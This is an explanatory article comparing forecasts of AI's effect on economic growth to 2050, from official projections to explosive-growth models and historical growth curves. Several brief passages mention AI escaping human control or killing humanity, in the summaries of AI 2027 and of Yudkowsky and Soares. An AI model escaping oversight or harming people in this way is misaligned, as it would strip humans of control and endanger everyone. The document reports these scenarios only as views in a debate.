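# Will advanced AI speed up science, manufacturing and economic growth? Why expectations for 2050 differ so widely

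## Growth, productivity and what a growth rate does by 2050

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In advanced countries it has been roughly 2% a year for about a century. Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise that rate by doing work that people now do, making the remaining workers more productive and helping to find new technologies. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), economists and AI researchers have published forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to yearly growth over the next decade.

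Much of that gap comes from real disagreement about the world, but some comes from people comparing numbers that measure different things. With a few definitions, readers can catch most of these mistakes.

### The basic terms

*What is generative AI worth?*, by Nguyen, defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, with price used as a stand-in for value. GDP growth is the yearly percentage rise in that total, adjusted for inflation. If a country sells the same loaves and haircuts as last year at prices 5% higher, its GDP growth is zero. Gross world product is the equivalent of GDP for the whole world.

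*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with the usual medium-run baseline of 2.0%. This is an increase of half a percentage point, the standard unit for changes in growth rates. It can also be described as a 25% increase in the growth rate, which makes the same change sound larger.

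Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technological progress, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery gets 3% more bread from the same bakers and ovens, its TFP rises by 3%. If it instead bakes twice as much bread by doubling its bakers and ovens, its TFP doesn't change.

A level effect makes an economy richer once, while a growth effect makes it grow faster for as long as the effect lasts. Suppose one invention makes everyone 10% richer and another permanently raises annual growth from 2% to 3%. After ten years, each has made the economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. After twenty-five years, the second invention's gain has grown to about 28%, while the first's is still 10%. But a level effect takes years to arrive, and in the meantime it looks exactly like a growth effect.

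Explosive growth is about ten times as fast as growth in today's richest economies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define growth as explosive when gross world product in a year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster halved world output and it then grew by 40%, that growth would not count, because output would still be below that peak.

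Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the strict sense, is AI that can do everything people can do, including physical work such as rewiring a house. Many people use the term for something weaker. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses the strict definition in its abstract, but its introduction describes AGI as AI that can do all *cognitive* tasks. Karger and colleagues use the term for systems that outperform the vast majority of current workers, especially in white-collar jobs with little physical work. An economy with the weaker kind of AGI still needs electricians, which greatly affects any growth forecast that assumes it.

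### Twenty-five years of compounding

An economy that grows at a rate $g$ every year is $(1+g)^{25}$ times as large after twenty-five years, and it doubles every $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ years. For a run from 2025 to 2050 that gives:

| Yearly growth | Output doubles every | Output in 2050 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.64 |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.85 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.36 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 10.8 |
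| 18% | 4.2 years | 63 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 706 |

The first row is business as usual, and the second is the survey median from Karger and colleagues. The third is what the economists in that survey expect if AI progress is rapid. Ten percent is about the fastest growth that any country has sustained for long. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, cites several East Asian economies that grew at this pace for long periods while catching up with richer ones. The 18% comes from a simulation by Korinek and Suh, and 30% is the usual threshold for explosive growth.

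Small differences between the growth rates at the top of the table compound into large ones by 2050. An extra half a percentage point of growth each year until then leaves the economy 13% larger, and growth of 3.5% instead of 2% leaves it 44% larger. These gains are large sums of money, but they would not make the world fundamentally different. At 30%, by contrast, the economy would grow as much in less than two years as it ordinarily does in 25.

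People sometimes mention even higher rates. At 1,000% a year, output multiplies by eleven every year and doubles about every three and a half months. Over twenty-five years, it would multiply by about 10^26, so anyone who mentions such a rate must mean a short burst.

The table also applies each rate to every year, though hardly anyone claims this for the high rates. If an economy grows at 2% for twenty years and then at 18%, by 2050 it is 3.4 times its starting size, rather than the 63 times it would reach at 18% throughout. The date when fast growth begins can therefore matter more to a 2050 forecast than the rate of that growth.

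### Comparing like with like

AI Frontiers compares two well-known economists. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has scenarios in which GDP growth reaches 18% a year. AI Frontiers calls this a 25-fold difference, which matches 18 divided by 0.71.

But the 0.71% is a total for a decade and the 18% is a rate for a single year. Spread over ten years, Acemoglu's figure comes to about 0.07% a year, which is how Karger and colleagues report it. On a yearly basis the gap is therefore about 250-fold, ten times wider than advertised. (It is a little wider again if one takes the published version of Acemoglu's paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), where the ceiling is 0.66%.)

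The ratio of 250 compares two different kinds of figure. Acemoglu's is extra growth, beyond what would have happened without AI. The 18% is total growth, and Korinek and Suh's economy grows at about 2% even in their business-as-usual scenario. Subtracting that leaves 16 points and a ratio closer to 225. The periods also differ. Acemoglu's figure covers the next ten years, while the 18% is the steady rate that a simulated economy reaches once machines can do every task, which takes twenty years in the baseline AGI scenario. Finally, Acemoglu estimates what will happen, whereas Korinek and Suh work out what would follow if full automation arrived.

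The last mismatch is the one between TFP and GDP, and it goes deeper than it seems. In Korinek and Suh's model, long-run growth under full automation is

$$\frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta}=\frac{0.5-0.04-0.10}{2}=0.18$$

where $A$ is the yearly output from each unit of capital, $\rho$ is how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption later, $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and $\eta$ governs how far people will put off consumption in exchange for a return. The technology term $A$ stays fixed throughout the simulation. Once machines do all the work, the economy grows because capital builds more capital, and no further technological progress enters into it. So this is an economy with GDP growth of 18% and TFP growth of zero. In Acemoglu's units, Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy would come out *below* his own forecast. No ratio between the two numbers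 means very much.

AI Frontiers discloses several such mixtures in the notes to its main chart, but includes no such note for the headline comparison in its text. Some of the forecasts behind the chart cover world output, and others cover a group of 47 countries. Where a forecast gives only the extra growth from AI, the chart adds a 2% baseline.

A single forecast can produce the same confusion. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025, Penn Wharton Budget Model) projects that AI's contribution to yearly TFP growth will be 0.01 percentage points in 2025, peak at about 0.2 points in 2032, and then shrink to a lasting effect of just under 0.04 points. In 2035, TFP and GDP are each 1.5% higher than they would be without AI. The gain grows to almost 3% over the following twenty years and reaches 3.7% in 2075. These figures all describe the same projected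 path, so a critic of AI hype could accurately quote the 0.04 points and an enthusiast the 3.7%. Mistaking the peak for an average would also mislead, because 0.2 points every year would add up to about 2% over a decade, while Arnon's total is 1.5%. In this projection, AI raises the level of output but has little effect on its long-run growth rate, since 0.04 points a year compounds to only about 1% over twenty-five years.

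Goldman Sachs also has a 1.5% figure, which AI Frontiers reports as additional productivity growth *each year* for a decade. That comes to about 16% in total, roughly ten times Arnon's 1.5%, which is the gain over the whole ten years.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP values things at their price, so it partly misses anything that people get for less than it is worth to them. Economists call the missing part consumer surplus, which is the gap between the most a person would pay for something and what it costs. Free chatbots are a likely source of it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of US adults how much money they would need to give up all such tools for a month. The average answer was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying these averages by twelve months and by the number of users, which rose from 98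 million to 115 million, gives a yearly surplus of $116 billion and then $172 billion, well above what AI companies earn in the United States. Nguyen, a co-author who keeps a running tally, estimates it at $183 billion by July 2026.

A small number of people who value the tools very highly raise the average and account for most of the total. The median user in March 2026 wanted only $11.40. Even at face value, $183 billion is about 0.6% of a US economy of some $30 trillion. The increase over the year, $67 billion, would have added roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth. That is about as much as Arnon's peak effect, which is not trivial but is too small to amount to explosive growth.

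Quality is a harder problem. Spending on AI is rising quickly, but what the money buys is improving much faster, as Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) observes. Statisticians account for such improvements with hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and tracks the price of an unchanged bundle. By this measure, US computer prices fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, although the prices shoppers paid fell much less. Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI. It estimates total US production of AI, counting both the running of models and the research and training behind them, and adjusts for quality using the prices developers pay for access to models.

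Better price data would help only to a limited extent because of how statisticians calculate real GDP growth. They average the growth in each good, weighted by its share of spending. When something becomes very cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their money on it, so its weight falls as its output soars. *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion piece in Gulf Times, gives an extreme example: a drug that gave everyone a hundred years of perfect health, made in automated factories on cheap fusion power, would add almost nothing to global GDP. This is right if the drug is nearly free from the day it appears, but a product that starts out expensive does add to measured growth as its price falls, for as long as people spend much on it.

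Trammell gives an example of the same mechanism. An economy makes one good, and its output grows 2% a year. Then full automation arrives, someone invents a second good, and productivity in both grows 30% a year for fourteen years. People already have enough of the first good, so they put all the new capacity into the second. By the end, they spend only 1/67 of their money on the first good. Productivity in the first good then starts to grow 100% a year, while productivity in the second stalls. GDP growth is now 1/67 of 100%, or about 1.5%. If nobody had invented the second good, GDP would be growing 100% a year, but everyone would be worse off.

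The result is strange, but the arithmetic is correct. Measured output had already grown 67-fold before the slowdown, so the example does not quite show a transformation missing from the statistics. Trammell answers that a succession of further new goods, each slow to improve at first, could hold measured growth down throughout. Jess Riedel objected in the comments that the slowdown comes from the shape of people's preferences and has little to do with automation or new products. Riedel thinks past growth remains a reasonable guide, and that AGI should bring fast GDP growth as long as some people want things without limit. Trammell does not consider his example a strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks it much more likely than not that advanced enough AI would eventually push world growth above 10%.

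Under particular assumptions, AI could transform the world while measured GDP growth stayed modest. That possibility does not excuse a failed forecast of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by output as statistical agencies measure it, including new products, so 3% growth in 2050 would count against them even if the world had been transformed.

GDP can also be slow to reflect major changes. The economist Diane Coyle, writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), calls it a lagging indicator at best, noting that steam and electricity took decades to register in official statistics and that the measured gains were surprisingly modest. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* gives the example of European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was fairly clear who would shape the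 next centuries. Yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

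## The range of expectations about the world in 2050

### The official projections

Governments need long-run growth forecasts to plan pensions and debt. The economists who produce these forecasts expect the world in 2050 to be richer, with an older population, but otherwise much like today.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes economic projections for the US Congress. According to its *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), US growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. In CBO's thirty-year projections, as reported by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a think tank concerned with public debt, growth averages 1.7% a year and slows to 1.5% by 2056. At the average rate, the US economy would be about two-thirds larger in 2056 than in 2026. CBO expects the population to rise only from 349 million to 364 million in that time, so output per person would grow by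 nearly 60%.

These numbers already include an effect from AI. CBO expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads, while an ageing population holds back the supply of workers. *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, puts CBO's allowance for AI at only 0.1 percentage points of productivity (presumably each year) from 2026 to 2036. An effect that small would be impossible to detect in one year's data, since CBO sees only a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5% and 3.9%. AEI also notes that the Trump administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, compared with CBO's 1.8%. That gap of 1.2 percentage points is twelve times CBO's allowance for AI.

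The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes similar projections for the world. In *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation*, Guillemette (2025) projects that global output growth will slow from about 2.9% a year today to 2.7% in the early 2030s and 2.1% in the early 2040s. Growth per person falls from about 2% to 1.25% by 2050. Interpolating between these figures gives a world economy roughly 1.8 times its present size in 2050, with the average person about 50% richer. China remains the largest economy until India overtakes it in the mid-2060s. Guillemette never mentions AI. He focuses instead on uncertainty about climate damage, which lowers world output in 2100 by 9% to 36% in the OECD's business-as-usual scenarios.

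CBO and the OECD expect growth to slow, as do most long-run forecasters. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) surveyed existing studies and found general agreement that growth in output per person will keep falling as populations age, technology advances more slowly, investment weakens and education levels stagnate. If they are right, a modest boost from AI would mostly offset this slowdown.

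Academic growth economists expect roughly the same. Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, described a survey of them in a talk at Stanford in October 2025. According to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, the respondents included Angus Deaton, Chad Jones and Robert Gordon. Respondents overwhelmingly expected global growth of around 2% a year over the coming century, and most gave a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 4%.

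This implies that most of these economists consider even a single decade of explosive growth in the next hundred years very unlikely. One decade of 30% growth and ninety years of 2% growth would average 4.5% over the century.

Economists may still expect AI to raise growth somewhat. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* poll asked US economists whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over ten years. After weighting by confidence, 46% agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The question didn't define "substantial", and an economist used to 2% growth might well apply the word to an extra half a percentage point, the median forecast Karger and colleagues found.

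In the mainstream picture of 2050, the population is a little bigger, technology is somewhat better, medicine has improved slightly and people live slightly longer. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher whose own expectations are very different, described it this way in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

In the median projection of Rennert et al. (2021), world population is still growing in 2050 and peaks at about 11 billion in the middle of the next century. In official projections for the United States, deaths outnumber births from 2030 onwards, and immigration accounts for all population growth. Spending on Medicare, the public health programme for older Americans, is projected to grow from 3.3% of GDP to 5.5% by 2056. CBO expects the share of Americans aged 16 or over in the labour force to fall only slightly, from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036.

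Even this world might surprise someone from today. *GDP per capita in 2050*, a forum post with income projections for the major economies, points out that income is correlated with consumption, leisure and mortality, so ordinary growth would still change how people live. A 50% rise in the average person's income worldwide is a big change, even if it happens too gradually to feel like one in any single year.

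### Forecasts of what AI will add

Other economists have tried to isolate AI's contribution. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen of their estimates. They come from:

- Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey;
- the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks;
- economists writing for the European Central Bank (ECB);
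- the Penn Wharton Budget Model, where Arnon works;
- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI;
- academics, including Acemoglu, Korinek and Suh, Aghion and Bunel, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

Cunningham puts all fourteen estimates in one column headed "annual excess growth", although several of them measure something else. The table below gives each estimate in its original terms. It leaves out Tytell (2024), whose estimate is 0.2 to 0.9 points a year, because Cunningham doesn't say what that range measures.

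| Forecast | Published | What it measures | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Current* | | | | |
| Arnon | Sept 2025 | Level of US productivity and GDP | To 2035 | 1.5% in total |
| OECD | June 2025 | Extra labour productivity growth, US and UK | Ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| IMF | April 2025 | Level of European productivity | Five years | About 1% in total |
| ECB economists | March 2025 | Level of euro-area TFP | Ten years | 2.9% in total |
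| Epoch AI | March 2025 | Total growth of gross world product | By 2035 | 30% a year |
| *History (before 2025)* | | | | |
| OECD | Dec 2024 | Extra US TFP growth | Ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Extra productivity growth | Ten years | 0.68 to 1.3 points a year |
| BIS | May 2024 | Level of GDP | Ten years | Almost 30% in total |
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | Level of US TFP | Ten years | At most 0.71% in total |
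| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Total GDP growth under full automation | Reached within twenty years | 18% a year |
| McKinsey | June 2023 | Extra productivity growth | To 2040 | 0.1 to 0.6 points a year |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | Productivity and output | Twenty years | 18% over the first ten years, plus 1 point a year throughout |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Extra US labour productivity growth | Ten years after wide adoption | Just under 1.5 points a year |

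Cunningham's single column misrepresents several of these estimates. It lists 2.8 points a year for Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, but that figure applies only to the first decade, and their scenario averages a little under 2 points over the full twenty years. The column also includes the 18% and the 30%, which are total growth rates rather than additions to growth.

The fourteen forecasts are also not fully independent. BIS economists assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and then worked out what that would do to GDP. At the low end, the ECB economists and the IMF both used Acemoglu's method. The IMF also kept his assumptions that AI can help with about 20% of tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, and that each automated task saves 27% of labour costs. Arnon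 uses the same 23%. If that number is too low, several of the modest forecasts are too low for the same reason.

The forecasts' inputs are also getting old. Acemoglu took the 20% from a 2023 assessment of what AI could do, so a forecast dated 2025 can rest on a view of AI from two years earlier. In May 2026, AI Frontiers still compared the two camps using only estimates from 2023 to 2025.

The largest number in the table, 30% average US growth over the next ten years, comes from Epoch AI's model under some reasonable assumptions. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has written that he doesn't personally predict this and expects growth of that kind to take longer. Korinek and Suh's 18% also depends on full automation arriving. None of the table's other forecasts adds more than about 3 points a year in any decade, which would take US growth from 2% to 5%. People who expect much more than this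 have mostly stated their views in other forms.

### AI that outdoes every expert at a computer

Cotra thinks the early 2030s will probably bring AI that can do any task a person can do remotely from a computer, and do it better than any human expert. It would beat the best virologists at the parts of virology that don't require a laboratory bench, and the best software engineers at software. She calls this "top-human-expert-dominating AI", a term from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It falls short of AGI in the strict sense because it can't do physical work such as rewiring a house, but it is far more capable than an AI that only outperforms most office workers.

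Cotra expects that by then weaker AI systems will already have spread through much of the economy and the world will look quite different. Change could then speed up, with the AI systems directing human workers to build robots for them. Within perhaps a year or two, the robots could be running chip factories, repairing the machines and gathering the raw materials. This is the full production loop, in which AI systems and robots do all the work needed to make more AI systems and robots. Cotra is very unsure how hard the physical part will be, though she thinks robotics is progressing quickly, for the same reasons as other AI. She expects a push to automate physical work whether or not people still control the AI.

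On Cotra's schedule, the loop would close around the mid-2030s, leaving about fifteen years until 2050. Growth of 30% a year over that period would multiply output about fifty-fold, though Cotra doesn't estimate the total increase herself. If the robots came ten years later, output would grow less than four-fold by 2050.

Tom Davidson takes a more cautious version of the fast view in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. He accepts the economists' main fact, that income per person in the most advanced countries has grown about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up and perhaps some of slowing down. But he still considers growth above 30% a year plausible this century. Because that period runs to 2100, he could be right even if 2050 looks much as CBO expects.

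In his Stanford talk, Besiroglu gave a rough calculation that implies even faster growth. A modern data-centre chip costs around $50,000 and, on common estimates, performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If software could use the chip as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, the chip could produce a person's yearly economic value and so pay for itself in about a year. If owners then spent the proceeds on more chips, the number of chips would double every year, which is growth of 100%. This result depends almost entirely on whether software can reach that efficiency. The calculation also assumes that manufacturers can make chips as fast as owners can pay for them, and that the work stays as valuable when there are many more workers.

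### Ten thousand years of progress

Cotra thinks there is "a pretty good chance" that the world in 2050 will be as different from today's world as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. She describes this as 10,000 years of progress instead of 25, and expects it to come from AI automating all intellectual activity.

She doesn't attach a probability or a growth rate. It is also hard to say what homes or hospitals would be like in such a world, for about the same reason that a hunter-gatherer could not have described ours. Her examples are technologies near their physical limits: spaceships approaching the speed of light, and machines that copy themselves as fast as bacteria while doing something useful. She says many people at the fast end of the range expect the world to get there, but through intermediate stages.

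According to Alma Mater, Besiroglu said that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a Dyson sphere by 2040 at 40%. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its energy. The figure is second-hand, and its exact wording matters, because a 40% chance that AI *could* build a Dyson sphere by 2040 is a much weaker claim than a 40% chance that one will exist by then. Besiroglu also named Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, among those who expect economic growth of more than 100% a year once AI can replace all human labour.

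AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed scenario of a fast transition. In it, AGI arrives by 2027 and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2030, and the world is radically transformed. Another publication from the same month argues that AI is a normal technology and will spread along the same path as earlier ones. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, compares the two in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* to show how much informed people disagree.

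AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, is a scenario told in dated instalments, with two endings. In one, the leading AI developers race ahead and the AI kills humanity, and in the other they slow down and people keep control. A reader can find the sequence of events plausible but the dates much too early. Even if everything happened ten years later, the transformation would be over well before 2050.

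Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a more abrupt change, and Cotra puts their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) at the far end of her spectrum. As she describes their view, someone works out how to make superintelligence at a time nobody can predict well. AI then goes rather suddenly from something like GPT-5 or GPT-6 to something so clever that people are like cats, mice or ants beside it. It can affect the physical world drastically and almost at once. The standard example is nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that build things very precisely and copy themselves.

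In this outcome everyone dies, as the book's title says, so growth forecasts don't really apply. Expectations for the population in 2050 therefore range from zero to a number still rising towards 11 billion. According to Cotra, futurists who worry about extinction from AI may disagree about how sudden the change will be, but they all think AI is likely to drive extreme technological progress within the coming decades.

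### From 0.3 points to 1,000% a year

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, described how widely opinions differ among thoughtful people who have studied the question. At the low end, people expect AI to add at most 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth, raising the current rate by about 15%. At the high end, they expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or even several thousand percent. He called this a 100-fold, 1,000-fold or 10,000-fold disagreement.

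The size of the gap between slow and fast expectations depends on the comparison. Dividing 1,000% growth by the 0.3 percentage points that AI adds at the slow end gives a ratio of more than 3,000, and at 3,000% growth the ratio reaches 10,000. But this compares total growth with extra growth. If ordinary growth is 2%, AI at the slow end raises the total to 2.3%, and 1,000% is about 430 times that. Doubling times are probably the fairest comparison, because they show how fast the world would change. At 2.3% the economy doubles about every thirty years, and at 1,000% every three and a half months, a ratio of about 100.

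Both of Wiblin's figures are peaks, and neither figure shows how long the peak would last. If AI added 0.3 percentage points to annual growth every year until 2050, the economy would end up about 8% larger than it would have been otherwise. A single year of 1,000% growth, with ordinary growth before and after, would leave it nearly eleven times as large. The two sides therefore expect very different worlds, even if the peak predicted at the fast end lasts only a year. Some estimates are lower than 0.3 points, since CBO allows for only 0.1.

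### What people mean by AGI

People can be at opposite ends of this range without noticing, because they use the same word for what they expect. Cotra encountered this in December 2024 at a panel at a New York Times conference, the DealBook Summit. The Times columnist Kevin Roose moderated the panel, which is recorded in DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). The DealBook Summit line-up listed ten people, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the investor Sarah Guo.

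According to Cotra, Roose asked early on whether AGI, which he defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten panellists raised their hands. Cotra did not, because she expected it to take somewhat longer. A little later he asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years. Eight panellists, again not including Cotra, said it would create more. If her numbers are right, at least six of the other nine panellists thought both that AI would probably be able to do everything people do within about five years and that it would create more jobs than it destroyed over ten.

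This puzzled her, and she pressed some of them on it. They quickly backed away from Roose's definition and asked what AGI really means. They said that in a way we already have it, and that people keep changing what counts as AGI.

The panellists Cotra pressed could have given two better answers. AI might be able to do a job well before it takes that job over, since employers might need more than five years to switch. Full automation also need not cause mass unemployment. In Cunningham's summary of Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario, everyone keeps a job while wages fall by about 85%, so a count of jobs would not show the disaster. By Cotra's account, though, the panellists made neither argument and had simply raised their hands for something milder than the question described.

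Cotra thinks this habit distorts people's expectations for 2050. Someone who believes that AGI is already here or will arrive next year sees that not much has changed and concludes that AGI isn't a very big deal. That person can then expect AGI in 2030 and also expect the years from 2025 to 2050 to bring roughly as much change as the years from 2000 to 2025, with AGI keeping ordinary progress going. Cotra expects AGI later than most of that panel did, but she expects far more change by 2050.

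Heads of AI companies can differ in the same way. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* covers a conversation at Davos in January 2026 between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei thought AI might eliminate half of all junior office jobs within one to five years. Hassabis expected it to create jobs in the near term, possibly more meaningful ones. Both agreed that the world after AGI would be uncharted territory.

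## What economic history suggests about acceleration

People who expect ordinary growth until 2050 and people who expect explosive growth both take what psychologists call an outside view, which means they forecast from the record of earlier cases and set aside the details of this one. But the first group uses about 150 years of data on income per person in the richest countries, while the second uses about 12,000 years of data on total world output.

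### Two records of growth

Over the shorter record, growth has been steady, with US output per person rising by about 2% a year since 1870. *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) notes that this trend survived two world wars, the collapse of the Bretton Woods currency system in 1973, several large bubbles and crashes, and big changes in interest rate policy. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet also arrived in this period without visibly raising the growth rate. Someone who sees AI as another technology of this kind would expect growth to stay at about 2%.

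But the steady trend must have begun at some point. If income per person had grown 2% a year for the past thousand years, people at the start would have lived on about one 400-millionth of today's income.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses a longer record, starting in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on about $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), for a world output of $1.6 billion. Output reached $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. It grew about 460-fold over the first nearly 12,000 years, an average of 0.05% a year, and then about 100-fold in two centuries, or 2.3% a year. According to Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Simply extending this pattern gives growth of 30% a year within decades.

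The two records also measure different things. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so nearly all growth in world output came from population growth. The early acceleration in Roodman's series therefore mostly reflects the population growing faster.

Davidson gives some weight to both records. He trusts the recent record more for the near future, because its data are better, and the long record more for distant dates. The year 2050 falls somewhere in between.

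### People, ideas and output

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the long acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It is a loop with three steps:

1. More people find more ideas. Only one farmer can use a particular plough at a time, but every farmer can use a better design for ploughs. An idea therefore helps a large population as much per person as a small one, and a large population finds more of them.
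2. Better ideas let the same land and labour produce more.
3. In a poor farming society, extra output means extra food, and more children survive. Population rises until income per person is back near subsistence.

The larger population then finds ideas faster still. In the simplest version, the growth rate of technology $A$ is proportional to population $P$, and population is proportional to technology:

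$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=cP,\qquad P=kA \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dA}{dt}=bA^2,\quad b=ck$$

Under ordinary exponential growth the right-hand side would be proportional to $A$, and every doubling would take the same time. Here it is proportional to $A^2$, so the growth rate itself rises with $A$. The time technology takes to double from any level $A$ is

$$\int_A^{2A}\frac{dx}{bx^2}=\frac{1}{2bA}$$

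The next doubling starts from $2A$ and so takes half as long. If one doubling takes 4,000 years, the next takes 2,000, then 1,000, then 500, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 8,000 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so the equation must fail before the 8,000 years are up, but it is unclear when.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and jokingly announced that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, has since fallen by half.

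Kremer also ran a test that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. Davidson reports that Kremer took five regions that had developed in isolation from each other and ranked them by population in 10,000 BCE. Their ranking by level of technology in 1500 CE was exactly the same. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120. However, the more populous regions probably also had more land and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the test can't show that population caused the differences in technology.

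### Where the curve leads

Roodman tested whether random shocks, such as plagues and the fall of empires, would make the explosion avoidable. He added them to the model, fitted it to his series and ran 10,000 simulated histories. The real history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit for a model with so few parts. But the model still predicts an explosion. Starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. A version of the technical paper posted this year, Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also gives 2047. Davidson used the model to estimate the first year of 30% growth and got a median of 2043.

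Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point before then. One reason is that innovations take time to spread. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be unstable, in either direction.

There are good reasons not to rely on the predicted date. In Roodman's simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, the median date for the explosion was 1527. The model also fits worst in the period we know most about. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data, while output at all four data points since 1990 was lower than predicted.

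On the fitted curve, output passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046. A curve of that shape requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, but the world economy is growing at about 3%. So the curve has already failed as a forecast for an economy run by people. It can be a guide to 2050 only if something restores the conditions under which it used to work.

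### One industrial revolution or a smooth law

The early data may be too poor to show any law of growth. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) reviews estimates of premodern growth, including archaeological datasets that Garfinkel believes economists had not analysed before. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-grounded datasets were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel is confident that growth rates rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend, and a one-off transition fits the data at least as well.

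He also raised two problems with Kremer's theory. With more recent data for one key parameter, the model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth. The history of agriculture also suggests that innovation mattered less to premodern growth than the model assumes.

Paul Christiano defended the smooth view in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. He accepted the main complaint about the data, that estimates of world population in the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5, which would remove the evidence that growth sped up between antiquity and 1500. But he pointed out that growth also accelerated between 1500 and 2000, when the data are much better. The rival model, with separate eras of steady growth for foraging, farming and industry, fits that period badly even though it has more adjustable parameters.

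This is a fair point, but it doesn't settle much. Davidson leans towards the smooth mechanism, but notes that a single slow step would also produce rising growth from 1500 to 1900. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous, even though his own arguments about AI rely on the acceleration.

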